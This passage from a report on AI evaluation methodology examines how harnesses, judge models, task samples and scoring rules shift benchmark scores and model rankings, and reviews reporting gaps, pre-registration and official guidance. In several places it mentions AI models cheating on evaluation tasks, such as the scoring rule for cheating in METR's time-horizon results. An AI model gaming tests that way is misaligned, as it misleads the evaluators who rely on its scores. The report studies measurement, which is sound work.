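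The error of 3.93 points is somewhat too low, because it counts the five known scores as perfect predictions and because those five were chosen using the same data. A stricter test predicted the scores of 27 newer models using only older models' scores and five known scores for each new model. The median error was 4.83 points, again counting the known scores as perfect. When two models' scores on a benchmark differed by at least 5 points, the predictions ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time.

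About four in five of the public scores come from the models' own developers, who generally choose the settings. The analysis therefore shows how well published scores predict each other, but not what would happen if every model were run with a different harness.

### Harnesses and cheating can change the answer

METR's comparison uses one set of runs, so it can't show how a different harness would change the result. It also doesn't vary the rule for scoring cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, changing that rule moved the result by far more than the factor of 2 that METR attributes to the choice of tasks.

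The harness can matter nearly as much as the model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the SWE-bench leaderboard, where teams submit different combinations of model and harness. The median gap between a model's best and worst results was 15.6 percentage points for models that appeared with more than one harness, while the median gap for harnesses that appeared with more than one model was 12.0 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, depending on which of nine harnesses it used.

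These medians cover different combinations, so they don't prove that the harness matters more. A statistical analysis of 20 overlapping combinations estimated separate effects for each model and harness, with a range of 47.9 points across models and 37.6 across harnesses. Teams also submitted their results at different times, and even repeat submissions of the same model and harness typically differed by 5.4 points.

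Changing the harness can change the ranking because some models lose more points than others, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. Messing measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, using results for 17 models and six harnesses. The benchmark's published error margins, which cover only repeated runs of the same tasks, don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. When Messing included uncertainty about the tasks and harnesses, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs.

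### Are rankings more stable than scores?

If a change to an evaluation shifts every model's score in much the same way, the ranking of the models should stay the same. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that this happened in image recognition. He calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

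Image recognition provides strong evidence that changing the test data can lower models' scores while barely changing their ranking. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes an attempt to rebuild the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test and by at least 11 on the new ImageNet test, but the order of the models barely changed. On one version of the new ImageNet test, none of the top 13 models moved by more than one place. Hardt describes ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. When researchers trained the main models of that period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

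Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to the benchmarks that combine many tasks to rank language models. One reason is that combined rankings can change when weak models are added. Another is that developers train language models on different data, so some are better prepared for a particular test than others. The older image models were all trained on the same data, which made their comparison fairer.

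Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested the second explanation with 61 small and medium-sized language models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs. When they trained every model on practice material for each benchmark before testing it, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs.

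Unequal preparation therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement. But the second set of rankings shows which models do best after extra training, not which are best as they are. Also, most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, which don't involve a harness.

Agent benchmarks are a harder test of Hardt's argument. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied generalizability theory to 22 of them. Their main analysis covers nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 harnesses, with almost 30,000 attempts. They calculated the reliability of two kinds of ranking from the same results:

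| What the evaluator wants to rank | Reliability on the nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Particular combinations of model and harness | 0.935 to 0.994 |
| Models, whatever harness they use | 0.148 to 0.841 |

An evaluator can therefore be confident about which combination did best but not about which model is best. Adding similar tasks, even infinitely many, would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75.

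Each benchmark had results from only two or three harnesses, so these estimates are imprecise. But other studies also found that switching harnesses can change how models rank. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports ranking reversals within a single benchmark. In the small tau-bench test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o tied for first of three models with one harness and came last with another.

Agent rankings can be stable when only the tasks change. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), 25 entries ranked in almost the same order on a new set of tasks as on the original set (Kendall's τ of 0.87), and their scores differed by only 2.7 points on average.

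Hardt's argument therefore partly holds for agents. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark where they compared the two, and rankings can hold when the tasks change. But a ranking of models from a single harness may change under a different harness.

### What applies to every test

No choice matters most in every evaluation. These studies suggest where an evaluator should look first:

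| Kind of test | Likely largest source of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Questions with an answer key | which questions are in the test |
| Open-ended answers graded by a judge model | which judge grades them |
| METR's time horizons | which tasks are in the set, unless the model often cheats |
| Agent tests used to rank models | which harness the models use |

The table is only a rough guide, because each row depends on a few studies and on the alternatives they compared. The arithmetic behind it applies more widely. Averaging reduces only the errors that vary across the results being averaged, so an evaluator who uses 10,000 tasks and one judge still has all of that judge's bias. It is usually a poor use of money to add more of what a test already has plenty of.

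Rankings are more reliable than scores only when a change to the evaluation affects the models about equally. Even then, they don't show whether a model has passed a fixed threshold, such as a safety limit. If a stricter judge moves every model from just above the limit to just below it, the decision changes even though the ranking doesn't.

Messing recommends starting with a small pilot that varies each choice likely to matter. For example, an evaluator could give 30 tasks to several models with two harnesses and have two judges grade every answer. If the judges agree but the models' ranking changes with the harness, the evaluator should spend the rest of the budget on testing more harnesses. Estimates from only two harnesses and two judges would be rough, but they would come from the test the evaluator plans to run.

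## Have scoring protocols been neglected?

One criticism of AI evaluation is that evaluators argue over which models and tasks to use, but usually pick scoring rules out of habit, without recognising that they have a choice. They would need to recognise this before they could try out other rules in a pilot. The criticism combines three claims: that researchers pay less attention to scoring than to tasks, that they don't justify the scoring rules they use, and that they often don't report them. The largest review of benchmarks supports the first claim only indirectly and didn't test the second.

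### What benchmark papers explain

For that review, *Measuring what Matters*, a team led by the Oxford Internet Institute began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini then removed papers that didn't seem to present a new benchmark for text or images, which left 522. In a trial on 50 papers, it had wrongly rejected one of the nine that a person would have kept. Finally, 29 expert reviewers read the 522 papers, kept 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each:

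| What the reviewers looked for | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Random sampling for at least some tasks | 17.1% |
| A justification of the task sample | not recorded |
| Exact matching for at least some scores | 81.3% |
| A justification of the metric | not recorded |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

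The reviewers noted which metric each paper used, how the paper combined its results and whether the metric seemed plausible, but not whether the researchers had explained their choice. The review therefore can't show how often researchers fail to justify their scoring rules. The high share of papers using exact matching could mean that researchers choose metrics by habit, but exact matching also suits any question with one short answer.

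The review does suggest that tasks get more attention than metrics, even from people who study the quality of benchmarks. Its published questionnaire has 17 questions about tasks and data and 10 about metrics. Its main chart, which The Decoder reproduced, tracks five practices, none of which is choosing a metric: defining the ability, sampling tasks, reusing data, using statistical tests and discussing validity. This is weak evidence of neglect, because there may be more to ask about a dataset than about a metric. About 80% of the papers reviewed also gave separate scores for parts of the benchmark, rather than only a single total.

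Some of the percentages are rough. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and they agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined the ability it tested. Their answers overlapped by 38% on average for how researchers had selected the tasks, and by 55% for the metric. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including many that developers now use when announcing models.

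In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gathered about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks. They started with well-cited papers and followed the citations in both directions, so they may have missed critics whom the others rarely cite. They sorted the complaints into nine issues, including poor documentation of data, weak construct validity, commercial pressure and gaming. Scoring problems appear within these broader issues. For example, the failure to repeat runs comes under the narrow scope of benchmarks, and the lack of scripts for reproducing results comes under gaming.

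Eriksson and colleagues also cite a check of 24 language-model benchmarks that found only four provided scripts for replicating the results and at most ten repeated the evaluation or reported statistical significance. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues write that the same check found 17 benchmarks without easy-to-run scripts, which would leave seven with them. By either count, readers of most of these benchmarks would have had to guess at details such as how a program extracted the answers.

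### What reports leave out

The best evidence on reporting comes from a database of about 102,000 public results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked whether each record included the basic settings needed to repeat the test: the temperature and maximum output length and, for tests of agents, the harness, plan and limits. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of these settings. The plan and limits were missing from every agent test.

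However, these settings mostly describe the subject, not the scoring protocol. Every case in the database had an entry for the type of score. That entry doesn't show how the evaluator treated unfinished answers or attempts to cheat, so scoring may still be poorly reported. But the database provides stronger evidence that evaluators underreport details of the system they tested than of how they scored it.

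Some of the missing information may also exist elsewhere. Reuel and colleagues filled the database partly by converting the output of evaluation software and copying public leaderboards, so they could easily have missed a setting that appears only in a paper's appendix.

Missing details would matter less if other evaluators regularly repeated the tests, but for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, the results came only from the developer or only from outsiders. In 181 cases, the database had results on the same metric from several organisations, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold doesn't account for chance, and the organisations may have used different prompts or harnesses, so it isn't clear how many of the differences are due to scoring.

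### Evidence against the criticism

Scoring certainly hasn't lacked theory. Psychologists have worked on it for more than a century, and Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, show how much of that work applies to AI. The simplest approach, classical test theory, treats a test score as a true score plus random error:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score and ε is an error that averages zero. An evaluator who reports a model's average accuracy implicitly uses this theory. Item response theory adds the difficulty of each question. Other measurement models estimate separate skills, or use the time a person takes to answer as further evidence. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, researchers have to consider scoring because they need a rule for rewarding behaviour before training can start. Legg and Hutter's treatment of early and late rewards belongs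 to that tradition.

Evaluators also use some of this theory. CAISI applied a statistical model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks to estimate how a language model would do on similar questions outside the test, how difficult each question is, and where the variation in scores comes from. ARC Prize publicly revised its scoring formula for ARC-AGI-3 within weeks of launch. METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended so much on the rule on cheating.

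Loose reporting need not produce misleading scores, either. Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its published score on GPQA Diamond with the result of Epoch AI's own test:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
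| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | **+2.8** | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch AI found no sign that any developer had raised its score by asking its model each question many times and submitting the most common answer.

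The check could have missed small exaggerations, though. With standard errors of this size, a difference had to be about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. The standard errors also appear to allow for luck in which questions are on the test, but the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so some of that luck should cancel out. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven scores that came from developers were higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. With so few models this could be chance, and even if it isn't, an error of one point would rarely matter to anyone choosing a model.

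GPQA Diamond is also an easy case because it has an answer key, so two evaluators who never discuss scoring will probably score it in much the same way. They are much less likely to choose the same judge model to grade an essay, and the judge was the largest source of error for open-ended answers in the studies by Messing and by Zhu and colleagues. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in the Oxford review used a judge model. Neglecting the scoring protocol was probably a minor problem for most of the others, but it is more serious for the long reports and agent tasks that evaluators have since adopted.

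### Why scoring might get less attention

Convenience is one likely reason. Average accuracy is easy to calculate and explain, and Jo and Wilson acknowledge that it suits developers who need quick feedback on each new version of a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that convenience can also affect what evaluators measure. Once they decide to grade automatically, they may drift towards abilities that a machine can grade easily. If so, the scoring rule helps to determine the tasks. For example, an evaluator interested in legal skill might use multiple-choice exam questions because a program can mark them, even though such questions are unlike most of the work lawyers do.

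Designers may also copy scoring methods from earlier benchmarks out of habit. Many of the benchmarks in the Oxford review reuse older material, and the researchers note that this limits the choice of metric. A designer who borrows questions with an answer key will often keep the old marking method too, though the researchers didn't count how many did.

Carro, Burnell and colleagues emphasise that companies have an incentive to report whichever metric or analysis makes their products look best. They point out that in recent reports, leading developers say little about why they chose their benchmarks, beyond the benchmarks' popularity, or whether they ran others and left them out. A finding by Reuel and colleagues fits this explanation. Where developers and outside evaluators had both reported a result, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the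 developers' records contained none. A simpler explanation is that companies write announcements for customers, who have little use for details such as the temperature setting. Neither finding shows that a developer chose a scoring rule because it was flattering.

Prestige is a more speculative explanation. Researchers may get more credit for a new set of tasks, which gets a name, a paper and perhaps a leaderboard, than for a better rule for scoring unfinished answers, which might get only a line in an appendix. But several critics cited in Eriksson and colleagues' review complain that work on datasets has low status compared with building models. Prestige may therefore explain why researchers neglect evaluation in general better than why they would neglect scoring in particular.

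### What each remedy would fix

Jo and Wilson want evaluators to say what a higher score is supposed to mean. They propose an Evaluation Card (unrelated to Reuel and colleagues' database, despite the name) with four questions:

- What does a higher score mean?
- Do the tasks depend on separate skills, and if so, which?
- Which sources of variation, such as wording or temperature, did the evaluator average over, and which were held fixed?
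- Do the conclusions survive under another plausible theory of the ability?

To show why the theory matters, they scored the same answers from seven open models in four ways. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, but sometimes differed in how they rated a single model. For example, one Qwen model was equally accurate on tasks about word categories and sarcasm, but its estimated ability under item response theory was lower on sarcasm because those questions were easier.

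Estimates of a model's abilities can differ more when theories divide an ability into skills. Suppose a model gets 80% of sarcasm questions right but only 30% of film-recommendation questions. If the evaluator assumes that both depend only on social reasoning, the model's social reasoning will look mediocre. If the evaluator assumes that recommending a film also requires world knowledge, and that a model needs both skills to succeed, the same results fit a model with 80% for social reasoning and 37.5% for world knowledge, since 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. In Jo and Wilson's data, adding world knowledge to the assumed skills markedly raised the models' estimated social reasoning.

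The card would make such assumptions visible, but it can't show which are right. Jo and Wilson also discuss the objection that a benchmark needs only to predict how well a system will work in practice, whatever its score means. They reply that prediction and interpretation serve different purposes, and that an unclear score can hide the reasons for a failure. The card seems most useful when a score is used to support a broad claim, such as that models are getting better at reasoning. A developer who only wants to check whether a training run broke something doesn't need it.

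A card written after the test can't prevent an evaluator from trying several scoring rules and keeping the best result. Suppose two models are equally good, and the developer of one can choose among three rules, each with a 50% chance of ranking its model first. If the rules were independent, at least one would rank that model first 87.5% of the time. Rules applied to the same answers tend to agree, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 50% unless the rules always agreed.

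PREP-Eval deals with this problem by having evaluators register their plans in advance, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. It divides an evaluation into six phases: setting goals, designing the evaluation, planning the project, collecting data, analysing it and drawing conclusions. Evaluators choose the metrics and the analysis in the second phase. At the end of the third, they submit the plan to a repository that records the date. They can change the plan later, but must explain every change in the final report. A company that doesn't want to reveal its plan to competitors can register it privately and show it to selected reviewers.

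An evaluator could get around registration by running the test first and registering the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that outside feedback on the plan would discourage this, since reviewers might request changes that an evaluator with finished results couldn't make. They illustrate the protocol with six examples, but five are existing studies that they fitted to it and the sixth is hypothetical, so it isn't yet clear how well it works in practice. Registration also can't fix a bad scoring rule. An evaluator who registers a faulty extractor and uses it as planned will still get the wrong answer.

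Publishing the result for each question would let readers check the calculation. Hernández-Orallo has argued for more access to results since at least 2023, when he and several colleagues published an article in *Science* about the problems with reporting only totals. With a list of grades, a reader can change the weights, subtract points for errors or calculate the correlation used in Miller's method for comparing two models. With the models' full answers, the reader can also replace the extractor or the judge. The main drawback is that publishing the answers to a private test may reveal its questions. Evaluators can avoid this by giving the records only to trusted researchers, but then fewer people can find mistakes.

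Few readers will recalculate anything, so evaluators could also report the range of scores that reasonable rules produce. This would extend the last question on Jo and Wilson's card to the rules for grading. In the earlier example about wrong answers, model A answers all 100 questions and model B leaves 40 blank. If a reasonable penalty for an error is anywhere from 0 to 1 point, A's score is between 20 and 60 and B's is between 50 and 55, so A's result depends far more on the penalty. The ranges overlap, but B leads for most of these penalties, so the evaluator should also report where the order changes.

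Someone still has to decide which scoring rules are reasonable. An evaluator could make a result look reliable by considering only similar rules, or make a rival's result look unreliable by including an absurd one. Registering the list of rules before the test would make both kinds of manipulation harder.

### What official guidance asks for

The EU's AI Act requires evaluations but says little about how to score them. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that Article 55 tells developers of general-purpose models to use "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art, but names no metrics. El Filali and Bedar think regulators deliberately leave the details to industry because methods change so fast. The EU's code of practice for these developers goes somewhat further. According to the International Network, its third appendix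 requires evaluations to show internal validity (the result is sound under the test's own conditions), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Evaluators can hardly show that a result is reproducible without recording how they scored it, so the reproducibility requirement covers scoring at least indirectly.

American guidance is voluntary. NIST's older framework for managing AI risk calls for documenting test sets, metrics and tools, but El Filali and Bedar note that it doesn't define what counts as sufficient evaluation. When NIST asked for comments on its draft guide to automated benchmarks in early 2026, it described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

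The International Network's guide, which builds on that draft, is much more specific about scoring. It asks evaluators to:

- choose a metric that fits the purpose of the evaluation, and document both the metric and the method of aggregation
- compare a judge model's grades with human grades on a representative sample
- report uncertainty, for example with standard errors or confidence intervals
- keep full records of the tested model's answers and the judge's assessments, along with the scoring settings

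The guide also warns evaluators against adjusting a protocol on the same questions they use for the final result. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustments and saving the rest for the reported score. This would stop an evaluator from rewriting a rubric until a particular set of answers passes. On small tests, however, it makes the reported score less precise. A fifth of GPQA Diamond is only about 40 questions, and a score of 75% on them has a standard error of almost 7 percentage points.

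These recommendations cover much of what the critics want, and the guide also describes registering plans in advance as best practice. But it recommends only that evaluators keep detailed records, not that they publish them. It tells evaluators who revise a rubric to document how the change affected the results, but it doesn't ask for a range of scores under other reasonable rules. It also leaves tests of agents largely to other documents, although it says that many of its practices apply to such tests. Rules about cheating, time limits and extra attempts can change scores the most in tests of agents.
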